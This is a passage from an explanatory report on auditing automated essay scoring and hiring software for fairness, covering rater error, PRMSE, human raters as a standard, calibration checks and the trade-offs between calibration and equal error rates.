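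On the first two questions, the significant results mostly reflect the large samples, since no two of the seven racial and ethnic groups differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations. The differences on the third question are more serious. Asian pupils gained 0.22 points on a four-point scale relative to American Indian and Alaska Native pupils whose answers had the same true score. Black, Hispanic and Pacific Islander pupils were also disadvantaged, by smaller amounts. The engine still cleared the usual QWK threshold of 0.70.

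To look for a cause, the researchers ran the same regression with each character pair in place of the machine score, then multiplied the group difference by the weight the engine gave to that pair. Of the five pairs that most favoured Asian pupils, four came from words in the question, such as "two" and "persuasive", which Asian pupils repeated more often. Their answers also contained more distinct pairs, 127 on average against 82 for American Indian and Alaska Native pupils. The engine tended to give higher scores to answers with more variety, and this alone was worth about 0.07 points.

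Johnson and McCaffrey leave it to subject experts to decide whether repeating the question's words is part of the skill being tested. It would be hard to argue that it is, because the comparison is between answers that human raters would on average have scored the same. A more sophisticated engine might not have this flaw, so the result is better evidence that the methods can find and trace a bias than that engines in current use have this one.

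### Measuring accuracy against the true score

Rater error also distorts estimates of how accurate an engine is. When a machine score and a human rating disagree, QWK counts the disagreement against the engine even if the rater was the one who erred. The **proportional reduction in mean squared error** (PRMSE) corrects for this:

PRMSE = 1 − E[(*M* − *T*)²] / Var(*T*).

The numerator is the engine's average squared error in predicting true scores. The denominator is the average squared error from giving every response the overall mean. A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the engine does no better than the mean. Although *T* is unobservable, the numerator is easy to estimate, because random rater error adds its own variance to the average squared disagreement:

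E[(*M* − *T*)²] = E[(*M* − *H*)²] − Var(*ε*).

In the invented example of English learners and other pupils, the average squared disagreement across all pupils was 0.27. If the error variance of the human ratings is 0.192, only the remaining 0.078 is due to the engine. Dividing 0.078 by a true-score variance of 0.448 gives 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives a PRMSE of 0.83.

In a 2020 paper, Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE by simulating 200 raters of varying consistency and 10,000 responses with known true scores. They compared one set of machine scores with the ratings of different pairs of raters. Without correction for rater error, the share of variance the engine seemed to explain ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, depending only on which raters they used. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the correct value of 0.80. Another common adjustment, which subtracts the engine's agreement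 with human raters from the agreement between two human raters, ranked some nearly perfect engines below mediocre ones.

PRMSE can also conflict with the usual statistics. In their 2023 study, Casabianca and colleagues report a PRMSE of only 0.25 for the question mentioned earlier, which had a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, and they take this as a sign of poor prediction. However, the three figures cannot all describe the same scores and responses. With equal means and equal spreads, a QWK of 0.86 implies a PRMSE of at least 0.72, and even with very unequal spreads PRMSE could not fall much below 0.43. The figures may come from different samples, or some may be based on rounded scores and others on unrounded scores. An auditor who finds such a conflict should check for these differences before concluding that the engine predicts poorly.

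There is no agreed threshold for PRMSE, and the main experiment in that study suggests why. Casabianca and colleagues took a picture-description question from an English test for pupils. The engine had a PRMSE of 0.986 on this question. They degraded its machine scores in several ways and recalculated the results of 11,532 pupils. In a shortened test where the question carried 8.7% of the marks, the original machine scores put 98.8% of pupils at the same proficiency level as human ratings did.

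| Change to the machine scores | PRMSE | Pupils at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 98.8% |
| Spread too wide | 0.68 | 98.7% |
| Every score raised by the same amount | 0.66 | 92.2% |
| Heavy random noise | 0.46 | 90.0% |

Two engines with almost the same PRMSE can therefore have very different consequences, at least in this one case. A programme has to work out how its own engine's errors affect its results.

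A high PRMSE is also not evidence of fairness. If the engine in the invented example marked a tenth of pupils down by a further 0.3 points, its PRMSE would fall only from 0.83 to about 0.81. Calculating PRMSE for each group helps, but like QWK, it is lower for a group whose scores are close together. For a group with half the true-score variance, the engine's PRMSE would be 0.65 instead of 0.83, so the audit report should also give the mean squared error for each group.

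### What the corrections need and assume

All these methods need a double-rated sample, and its absolute size matters more than its share of the total. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 double-rated responses, or perhaps 500 if the two raters' scores correlate above 0.65. In their simulation, samples of only 100 responses scored by inconsistent raters sometimes gave a PRMSE of about 1.6, which is impossible for a real engine. Many programmes already collect enough, since US states typically have a second person score 10% to 20% of written answers, according to Palermo's *The Quest for Consistency*.

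Correcting for rater error with a poor estimate of it can distort results as much as ignoring it. With 50 double-rated essays, a true reliability of 0.7 could easily be estimated at between 0.52 and 0.82. At 0.52, the corrected regression would show a false gap of 0.17 points against group A, slightly larger than the false gap the correction was meant to remove. With 1,000 essays, the remaining error would usually be under 0.03 points. For programmes with small groups, *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes a test designed to work in small samples.

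The double-rated responses must also be a random sample of all responses. They can't just be essays that software refers to people because they are unusual or borderline, as in Texas, since raters may disagree about those more than about ordinary essays. Here too, the audit should exclude training essays, because an engine that has learned some of the raters' errors will look too accurate once the auditor subtracts the error variance.

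Some assumptions are only approximately true. The standard model assumes that rater error is equally large at every true score, but on a four-point scale nobody can overrate an essay that deserves a 4. It also assumes that the error is equally large in every group, which an auditor can check by comparing how often two raters disagree about each group's essays. The regression assumes that machine scores rise in a straight line with true scores. If the engine compresses scores near the top, it can appear biased against a group with many excellent essays, even though it underrates excellent essays from every group.

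The most important assumption is that raters' errors are random and independent of one another. Assigning raters at random helps, because it prevents one harsh rater from marking most of a group's essays. But it cannot remove an error that all the raters make, such as marking down a dialect. Two ratings of the same essay will still agree, so the formulas will count the lost marks as part of the true score. An engine that takes off the same marks will then show no differential prediction bias, while one that judges the dialect fairly will seem to favour the pupils who use it.

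## Deciding how far human judges can serve as the standard

Statistical corrections cannot remove an error that all the raters make, so an auditor also has to decide how far to trust the raters. That depends on how she will use their ratings. Developers use human ratings to train scoring software, auditors use them to measure its accuracy, and vendors often use them to claim that their software outperforms human raters. The same set of ratings frequently serves all three purposes, although each needs different evidence.

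### Labels, yardstick and rival

A testing programme can reasonably train an engine on its raters' scores if it has independent reason to believe that the raters apply the scoring guide well. A close fit between the engine's scores and the raters' scores is not evidence of this, since an engine can fit bad ratings just as closely.

Human ratings can support the claim that an engine scores essays as trained people would. A programme that switches to software needs to know this if it wants this year's scores to mean the same as last year's. But matching human ratings does not show that the scores are fair. If every rater takes 0.2 points off essays in a certain dialect for features that the scoring guide does not penalise, an engine that matches the raters will take off the same 0.2 points, which is a quarter of a standard deviation if human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8.

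| | Average difference from the raters | SMD for dialect speakers | Average difference from what the guide requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A copies the raters | 0 | 0 | 0.2 too low |
| Engine B does not penalise the dialect | 0.2 higher | 0.25 | 0 |
| Engine C penalises the dialect twice as much | 0.2 lower | −0.25 | 0.4 too low |

Engine A passes every agreement test, including those for each group, but is still unfair to dialect speakers. Engines B and C exceed the usual SMD limit of 0.10 by the same margin, yet B is the fairest of the three and C the least fair. The sign of the SMD does not show whether an engine is fair either, because an engine that was too generous to dialect speakers would also have a positive SMD.

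Real departures from human ratings can be just as hard to judge. For *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) had six GPT and Llama models score 5,269 essays without training on human ratings. Compared with people, the models gave higher scores to short or undeveloped essays and lower scores to longer essays with minor errors in grammar or spelling. Part of this difference may be the familiar tendency of models to score towards the middle of the scale, since people tend to rate short essays low and long ones high. A heavier penalty for small errors would hurt second-language writers, but if the scoring guide tells raters to count such errors and they overlook them, the models' scores could be closer to what the guide requires.

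*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that a language model's scoring errors for non-native writers increased when it correctly identified them as non-native, although the effect reversed on one of the writing tasks. The increase could reflect bias against non-native writers, or essays with obvious second-language features could be harder to score.

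To test the claim that scoring software does at least as well as human raters, an auditor needs a standard that neither the software nor the raters helped to set. Otherwise the result depends on whose scores went into the standard.

### Bias in human ratings

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, describe several habits that make raters differ. A *severe* rater scores consistently lower than others and a *lenient* one consistently higher. A rater with a *central tendency* avoids both ends of the scale, which lowers the scores of strong writers and raises those of weak ones.

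Even trained raters can disagree widely. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, analysed 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Each of 80 trained raters had scored every essay overall and on ten separate qualities. Agreement on the overall score, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for identical scores, 0 for agreement no better than chance), was only 0.30. It rose to 0.58 when the researchers kept just the 12 raters who scored consistently on every quality.

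The same essays show signs of a *halo effect*, in which a rater's overall impression influences the scores for particular qualities. The raters gave their overall score first. A randomly chosen rater's overall score correlated at 0.76 with the panel's reference score for logic, compared with only 0.72 for the rater's own logic score. Good writers tend to be good at several things, so a halo effect cannot explain all of the overlap between scores. But the effect matters for an exam like STAAR, which scores ideas and conventions separately. If spelling errors lower a rater's general impression, an English learner may lose marks for them in both scores, and an engine trained on the ratings will reproduce this pattern.

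Accent could have a similar effect when raters listen to recordings. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect in 9,505 answers to one speaking question from an English test for second- and third-graders. They matched pupils by overall proficiency on the test rather than by human rating, so they could check the raters as well as the software. Neither the human scores nor those of a model that used transcripts differed significantly by gender or among seven home languages.

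This is weak evidence that accent makes no difference. The typical answer lasted under five seconds and about 77% of pupils got the top score, which left little room for bias to appear. In the machine scores, the difference between Vietnamese and Spanish speakers narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.0025, against a threshold of 0.0018). The researchers expect that scores might be more biased for longer answers and older pupils.

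### Bias in hiring

An experiment that changes only the signal of group membership can measure a prejudice even if everyone shares it. Researchers who study hiring do this by sending employers fictitious applications.

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison. The researchers sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. Work histories and other details varied at random. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

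The impact ratio is 0.92, so this process would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule. Yet the names caused the gap, because they were randomly assigned to applications. An auditor who saw only the ratio would have no reason to suspect discrimination.

The average also hides large differences between employers. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts Black applicants lost, which implies an average gap of roughly 5 percentage points at those companies and a little over 1 point at the rest. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Men and women had about the same contact rate overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points.

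These gaps come from each company's whole hiring process, which may include software as well as recruiters. But they varied little between the commercial platforms that ran the companies' hiring websites, so screening software probably does not explain why some companies had larger gaps than others.

### People and software on the same cases

Few studies report group gaps in both human and automated judgments of the same cases. In education, the science-test study by Wang and colleagues did so, and found a slightly wider gap in the engine's scores than in the human ratings.

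*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters find candidates for employers. From April 2023 to July 2025, software offered the recruiters a list of 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters could consult the list before searching the database themselves, or skip it. The researchers took the share of women with online CVs who were selected and divided it by the same share for men.

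| Who chose the candidates | Vacancies | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Software alone (hypothetical) | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list | 37,070 | 0.85 |

To calculate the software-only figure, the researchers took as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter had contacted. The fairest comparison uses only the 37,070 vacancies for which recruiters consulted the list. For those vacancies, the ratio was 0.71 for the software's top choices and 0.85 for the recruiters' final choices. Much of the improvement came from candidates the recruiters found in their own searches after seeing the list (0.88), although those they picked from the list were also more balanced (0.79) than the software's top choices.

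Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are fairer than either alone. They have good evidence that recruiters improved on the software, but weaker evidence that the software improved the recruiters. Recruiters chose when to consult the software's list, partly based on the industry and how hard the vacancy seemed, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could come from the kinds of job involved.

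The ratios also aren't adjusted for qualifications, and they pool all kinds of jobs, which can create a gap by itself. Occupation doesn't explain the whole gap, because men had the higher contact rate in 74 of 87 job categories, but some of the women and men within those categories may still have differed in experience. These recruiters also don't represent recruiters in general, because Jobindex hid candidates' names, photographs and gender from them. Recruiters who can see a name might have a ratio below 0.81.

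Random assignment would solve the problem of different jobs and candidates. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, these applicants also reported gender discrimination half as often.

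That survey result shows how fair the interviews felt. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* reports that there was no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated. To compare actual treatment in such an experiment, an auditor would calculate the ratio of women's to men's offer rates under each kind of interviewer. If the two ratios differed by more than chance could produce, the difference would have to come from the interviewer. The difference would still not show which ratio was closer to what the applicants deserved.

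### What "as good as two humans agreeing" means

Vendors often say that their engine agrees with human raters as well as the raters agree with each other. This is a lower standard than it sounds. If raters' errors are independent, two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of a single rating. An engine whose scores correlate with true scores at *ρ*, and whose errors are unrelated to the raters', will correlate with one rater's scores at

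*ρ* × √*r*.

The engine's correlation with a single rater equals the correlation between two raters, *r*, when the engine's correlation with true scores, *ρ*, is √*r*. One rater's scores also have a correlation of √*r* with true scores, so an engine that meets the standard is about as accurate as one rater working alone. With a reliability of 0.7, the engine needs a *ρ* of 0.84. With a reliability of 0.5, it needs only 0.71, so a vendor could make the standard easier to meet by training its raters badly.

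*Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* shows how much the choice of reference matters. On the main set of French exam essays, individual raters had a QWK of 0.91 with the reference and the best engines had 0.89. But the reference came largely from those same raters' scores, which gave them an advantage. Another 961 essays had each been rated by between 9 and 55 people. Against the reference based on those ratings, the best single engine reached 0.92, while two raters drawn at random for each essay reached 0.88 and 0.89. The engine matched the reference level exactly on 67% of essays, and the raters did so on 59% and 65%.

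The researchers warn, with good reason, against calling such results superhuman. The engine outperformed a single rater, but the exam always uses two and adds a third when they differ by more than one level. The engine also made some mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. It placed some essays two levels too low because they contained many spelling errors, although human raters had recognised their fluency. One candidate had typed "è" for "e" throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight. A French reader could easily understand the essay, but the software could not score it properly. The exam provider now uses an engine alongside human raters.

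Bannò and colleagues found that language models had a similar advantage over single raters, but it disappeared when they combined raters. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated at 0.94 with the reference from the 12 selected raters, while a single rater's correlated at 0.78. On the harder task of identifying each writer's relative strengths and weaknesses, two raters together outperformed all three language models on average, although it took three raters to do so for logic.

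A small study can easily make software look as good as people. Jiao and colleagues gave four writing tasks in Chinese to 30 American students, then had two certified raters and ten language models score the texts. On every task, at least one model agreed better with one of the raters than the raters agreed with each other, but this happened in only 11 of the 80 comparisons between a model and a rater. A testing programme has to choose a model before it knows which will do best on the next task. One of the raters had supplied the models' examples and guidance, so agreement with that rater was not an independent test.

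*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results from studies of language models that scored schoolchildren's short answers, to test whether human agreement on a question predicts how well software can score it. It found no detectable relationship between how much human scorers agreed with each other on a question and how much the models agreed with people. Some of the questions that people scored most consistently were among the hardest for the models, which did worse on reading questions than on science questions.

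All 890 results concern the same ten questions, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The general language models Hardy discusses, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, are also well behind current ones. Still, Hardy sensibly advises using human agreement to check the quality of the labels and testing the software separately on each question. Otherwise a programme might automate the questions that its raters find easiest, on the assumption that they are easy for the software too.

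### Choosing a standard

An auditor can choose among several standards, and each leaves some bias in place.

| Standard | Main cost | What it corrects | Bias it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | One reading per response | Nothing | That rater's habits and any shared prejudice |
| Two raters | Two readings per response | Some random error, and allows the auditor to estimate the rest | Shared prejudice |
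| Expert panel | Many readings per response | Most random error and individual habits | Prejudice common among experts |
| Raters from the affected group | Recruitment and training | Outsiders' misunderstanding of a dialect or accent | Leniency towards the group, or prejudice that its members have absorbed |
| Other test questions | A longer test and a large sample | Bias specific to one question or its scoring | Bias that affects the whole test |
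| Later outcomes | Long delays and missing data on people who were rejected | Raters' beliefs that turn out to be wrong | Unfairness in the outcome itself |

A panel can be expensive because it requires so many readings. The 961 French essays needed at least 8,600, compared with about 1,900 for ordinary double rating. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.7, the average of nine has a reliability of 0.95. But averaging does not remove a dialect penalty that all nine raters share.

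Choosing panel members for consistency, as Bannò and colleagues did, could even strengthen a bias that most raters share. If most raters penalise a dialect, a rater who does not will seem inconsistent with the others, and the selection may remove the one person who was following the guide.

Raters who know the dialect can help reveal the problem. An auditor could have two panels score the same essays without seeing each other's ratings, one drawn from the usual raters and the other from qualified raters who grew up with the dialect. Both panels should also score essays by other pupils, because the second panel may simply be more lenient to everyone. The auditor would then measure how much more the panels differ on dialect speakers' essays than on the others. Detecting an extra difference of 0.1 points with 80% power takes about 200 essays from each group, or 2,400 readings in total, if each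 panel has three raters per essay, the error variance is 0.192 as in the earlier example, and there is no other source of disagreement.

If the panels differ, the auditor still has to find out why. The usual raters may be penalising features that the guide permits, or the new raters may be overlooking features that it prohibits. Someone with authority over the test has to decide what it should measure. Agreement between the panels would be reassuring but not conclusive, because people can learn at school to look down on their own dialect.

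Using other test questions as the standard, as Kwako and colleagues did, avoids the need for a special panel. But if the whole test is unfair to a group, the group's overall proficiency score falls along with its score on the question being examined, so that question looks fair by comparison. Later outcomes are the only standard in the table that does not depend on raters or on the test. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment on job interviews, used this standard to compare an AI assessment with recruiters and reports that the AI assessment predicted applicants' later employment substantially better. However, employment also depends on other employers' decisions, so a system could predict it well partly by predicting discrimination.

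For a graduation exam, the most defensible choice is probably to have two raters score the whole audit sample and a larger, more varied panel score part of it. Classroom feedback may not justify that expense.

### Is it enough to be less biased than people?

If no standard is free of bias, perhaps software need only be less biased than the people it replaces. Someone has to decide whom to interview, so rejecting an imperfect tool leaves the decision to recruiters who are also imperfect. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, a penalty of 2.1 percentage points meant about 880 fewer contacts for Black applicants over 41,806 applications. With a tool that had a 1-point penalty, they would have lost about 420. Refusing to use that tool until it was perfect would have harmed the applicants the refusal was meant to protect. Software may also be easier to improve, because a developer can rerun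 thousands of past cases after every change.

This is a strong argument against holding software to a standard that nobody meets, but it depends on which people the software replaces. If an employer's recruiters have a 1-point gap, a tool with a 1.5-point gap would not make its hiring fairer, even if the tool beats the national average. A vendor's comparison with recruiters in general therefore can't replace data on the employer's own recruiters.

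Scale adds a further difficulty, because one tool can replace many people whose biases differ. In the same experiment, companies' gender gaps roughly cancelled out. Suppose all 108 companies adopted a tool with a 1-point gap against women. If the companies' gaps follow a bell curve, the tool would be less biased than about 70% of the processes it replaced. Yet women would face a disadvantage across the whole market, when before they had faced none on average. A woman rejected by one company could no longer expect to find others that favoured women. Similarly, an applicant rejected by a shared model at one company may also be rejected by others that use it.

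Repeated errors can have the same effect on a pupil. In the earlier invented example, one rater's error on an essay had a standard deviation of 0.44 points and the engine's had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the engine was more accurate. If a pupil's grade is the average of five essays, each marked by a different rater, the raters' errors partly cancel and the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.20. But if the engine misjudges the pupil's style in the same way every time, the standard deviation of its average error stays at 0.28. Real engines partly repeat their errors, so an auditor should measure errors per pupil as well as per essay.

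Replacing human raters with software can also weaken appeals. A pupil who thinks a rater was unfair can ask for a second rater, whose errors are at least partly independent of the first's. Running the same engine again will usually produce the same score. A programme can solve this by keeping enough trained raters to hear appeals, but that reduces the savings from using software.

Employers usually have more options than keeping today's recruiters or adopting one particular tool. Kline and colleagues found much smaller racial gaps at companies that contacted applicants through a central office. Centralisation may not be the cause, but an employer could try it without buying any software. The Jobindex results suggest that recruiters can also correct some of a tool's imbalance. This may not happen everywhere, since Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse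 than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, apparently because they paid less attention. An employer who combines people with software should therefore audit the decisions they reach together, because testing each separately would not reveal either effect.

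## Checking calibration and later outcomes

Some scores predict a later outcome, such as whether a student will pass a course or an applicant will do the job well. An auditor can wait and compare the prediction with what happened, without relying on raters. This tests the sufficiency condition, under which the same score should imply the same outcome for every group.

### A calibration check for each group

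Suppose a college uses software to estimate each new student's chance of passing first-year writing. Everyone takes the course whatever the estimate, so the college eventually learns how all of them did. The auditor then takes four steps:

1. Sort the students into bins by predicted chance, with the same boundaries for every group.
2. For each group in each bin, calculate the average prediction and the share who passed.
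3. Put a 95% confidence interval around each share.
4. Average the gaps between prediction and result, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its number of students. The result is the group's **calibration error**.

As a formula, the last step is

calibration error = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) × |observed rate − average prediction|,

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of the group's members in bin *b* and *n* is the size of the group. Here is an invented result.

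| Average prediction | Other students who passed | Second-language writers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% of 400 (36–46%) | 52% of 100 (42–62%) |
| 60% | 60% of 800 (57–63%) | 69% of 100 (59–77%) |
| 80% | 79% of 800 (76–82%) | 83% of 100 (74–89%) |
| Calibration error | 0.6 points | 8 points |

The interval for second-language writers excludes the prediction only in the lowest bin, but in all three bins more of these students passed than the software predicted. In total, 204 passed, compared with a predicted 180. If the predictions were right, a difference that large would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If a college sent everyone in the lowest bin to a remedial class, most of the second-language writers it held back would not have needed the class.

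The calibration errors themselves are harder to compare because they ignore whether each gap is positive or negative, so gaps due to chance can't cancel out. With these numbers of students, even perfect predictions would produce an average calibration error of about 3.7 points for the second-language writers and 1.4 for the others. An auditor can find these baselines by simulation, repeatedly drawing random outcomes from the predicted probabilities and recalculating the error each time.

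### Why the choice of bins matters

A wide bin can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose half of a group has a predicted 50% chance of passing and the other half 70%, but 60% of each half pass. In a single bin, the average prediction matches the actual pass rate. With a separate bin for each half, the calibration error is 10 points. Bins can also be too narrow, since the pass rate among three students is a very unreliable estimate of the true rate.

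Wide bins can also make a fair model look biased. In a bin from 60% to 80%, one group's predictions might average 74% and another's 66%. If both are accurate, the groups' pass rates will differ by eight points. The auditor should therefore compare each group's pass rate with its own average prediction, not with the other group's pass rate.

It is safest to fix the bins before seeing outcomes, put one boundary at the actual cut-off, and report whether the conclusion holds with a different number of bins. Regression doesn't need bins, but it assumes a shape for the relationship between score and outcome.

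### Comparing regression lines

When the outcome is a number, such as a grade average, testers usually fit the model that Anne Cleary introduced in 1968:

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*X* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*XG* + error.

*Y* is the outcome, *X* is the test score, and *G* is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for the comparison group. If *b*₂ and *b*₃ are both zero, one line fits everyone. If only *b*₂ differs from zero, the two groups' lines are parallel but have different *intercepts*, so one group does better than the other at every score. If *b*₃ differs from zero, the *slopes* differ, and a common line might overpredict outcomes for a group's high scorers and underpredict them for its low scorers.

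A simpler version fits one line for all groups and averages each group's *residuals*, the actual outcomes minus the predicted ones. In *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) did this for 223,858 students at 171 American colleges. They work for the College Board, which owns the SAT admissions test. They fitted a separate line at each college so that differences in grading standards between colleges would not distort the results.

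| Group | Residual using SAT scores | Using high school grades | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Black students | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic students | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White students | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian students | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

These figures are in grade points, and the average first-year GPA was 3.03. Women did better than the SAT predicted and Black students did worse. High school grades, which critics of testing often prefer, overpredicted Black students' results by more than the SAT did. Marini and colleagues call the gaps minor because, with both predictors, only one very small group's residual reached 0.2 standard deviations. That describes their size fairly, but a college that ranked applicants on the common line would still undervalue women by about 0.2 grade points relative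 to men.

In *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, Aguinis and Culpepper (2023) tested directly whether slopes and intercepts differed between groups, using older College Board data and combining test scores and high school grades into one predictor. They compared Black with White students in 247 entering classes and Latino with White students in 264. In every class, the model with different slopes and intercepts fitted best. This uniformity is surprising, since chance alone should favour a simpler model in some of the smaller classes. The result shows which model predicts best, not how large the differences are. Dahlke and Sackett (2022) measured the size of the bias and concluded that it was small and mostly took the form of overpredicting the grades of underrepresented groups.

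Results differ in other settings. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found that admissions test scores did not underpredict the grades of less advantaged students at several highly selective colleges. But *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* found that, in a garment factory with 972 workers, a cognitive test predicted output better for Black employees than for White employees, and a common cut-off would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. An auditor cannot assume that either pattern will hold for a new scoring system.

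Measurement error can produce an intercept gap by itself. Suppose that true skill predicts grades identically in both groups, with a slope of *β*, and that the test has the same reliability in both. Aguinis and Culpepper's equations then reduce to

gap in intercepts = *β* × (1 − reliability) × (difference in average true scores).

If *β* = 1, reliability is 0.9 and one group's average is 0.8 standard deviations lower, the common line overpredicts that group's outcomes by 0.08 relative to the other group's. The same arithmetic created a false gap when an auditor matched essays by noisy human ratings. Here the gap is real, because students from the two groups with the same observed score go on to earn different average grades. The test therefore fails sufficiency, even though it treats equally skilled people equally.

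### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

An invented example shows the same conflict in a yes-or-no decision. Two groups of 1,000 people apply for a job. In group 1, 500 would succeed, and in group 2, 320 would, so the groups' *base rates* (the shares who would succeed) are 50% and 32%. The model gives everyone a score of 0.8 or 0.2 and is perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the high scorers and 20% of the low scorers in each group would succeed. To match the base rates, 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2 must score 0.8.

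The employer selects the high scorers. In group 1 it takes 400 of the 500 capable people, or 80%. In group 2 it takes 160 of 320, or 50%. A capable person in group 2 is therefore much less likely to be selected, even though a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who would succeed, and the same average score in both groups for people who would not. When base rates differ, a better model therefore cannot meet all three unless it predicts perfectly.

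A few lines of algebra show why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, *p*. If people who would succeed have an average score of *x* and the rest have an average of *y*, then

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, so *y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so *p* must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. In the example, *x* is 0.68 in group 1 and 0.50 in group 2. An approximate version of the theorem also holds. If a model nearly meets all three conditions, its predictions must be nearly perfect or the groups' base rates must be nearly equal. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers.

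Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result about decisions at a cut-off. In hiring terms, her formula is

share of incapable people selected = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × share of capable people selected,

where *v* is the share of selected people who succeed. If *v* is the same in two groups and *p* differs, the other two shares can't both match. Strictly, equal *v* is not the same as calibration. A calibrated model with many score levels could have equal error rates at one cut-off, but the people it selected would then succeed at different rates.

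Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer answered that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true. Because recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants, ratings that were equally accurate for both groups would inevitably produce some imbalance in errors. That imbalance could still harm Black defendants who never reoffended by leading to longer sentences.

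### Which condition should give way

The model can't distinguish among people with the same score, so the employer in the example would have to choose among them at random.

| Whom the employer selects | Capable people selected (group 1 / group 2) | Selected people who succeed | Incapable people selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All high scorers | 80% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 6% |
| 312 high scorers from group 1, all 200 from group 2 | 50% / 50% | 80% / 80% | 12% / 6% |
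| All high scorers, plus 480 low scorers from group 2 | 80% / 80% | 80% / 38% | 20% / 62% |
| 338 high scorers from group 1; 200 high and 65 low scorers from group 2 | 54% / 54% | 80% / 65% | 14% / 14% |

The last option equalises both error rates, but mostly by rejecting capable people from group 1. That group loses about 130 successful hires, while group 2 gains 13.

The testing profession has traditionally put calibration first. Kleinberg and colleagues take no side, but they give a good reason for doing so. If a score of 0.8 means less for one group than for another, users of the scores have an incentive to treat the two groups differently. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) adds a practical objection to fairness constraints on pretrial release decisions. Using data from the same Florida county, it finds that such constraints can substantially reduce public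 safety.

But a capable applicant in group 2 has done nothing to deserve a worse chance than a capable applicant in group 1. Nancy Cole argued in 1973 that fair selection should give people who can succeed the same probability of selection whatever their group. Chouldechova would, at least in some cases, let the accuracy of a high-risk rating differ between groups so that the error rates can match. She is concerned with penalties, where a false alarm seriously harms an innocent person. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues count at least six kinds of fairness, so an institution has other choices to make too.

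For hiring and admissions, it seems best to require calibration and also publish the share of capable people selected from each group, where an estimate is possible. A large gap between groups is a reason to look for better information about the applicants the model cannot distinguish. If the model in the example could give scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and remain calibrated, selecting the high scorers would include 90% of capable people in group 1 and 77% in group 2. The gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 13 without anyone adjusting scores by group.

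### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

An actual employer could not fill in that table. It would see 80% of its hires succeed in each group, and the calibration check would pass. It would never learn about the capable people it rejected, 100 in group 1 and 160 in group 2. It also could not discover that the score of 0.2 was too low for one group, because it hired nobody with that score.

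Selection also makes a test look less predictive than it is, because people above a cut-off have similar scores. Statisticians refer to this as *range restriction*. If selection depended only on the score, and the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among all applicants is

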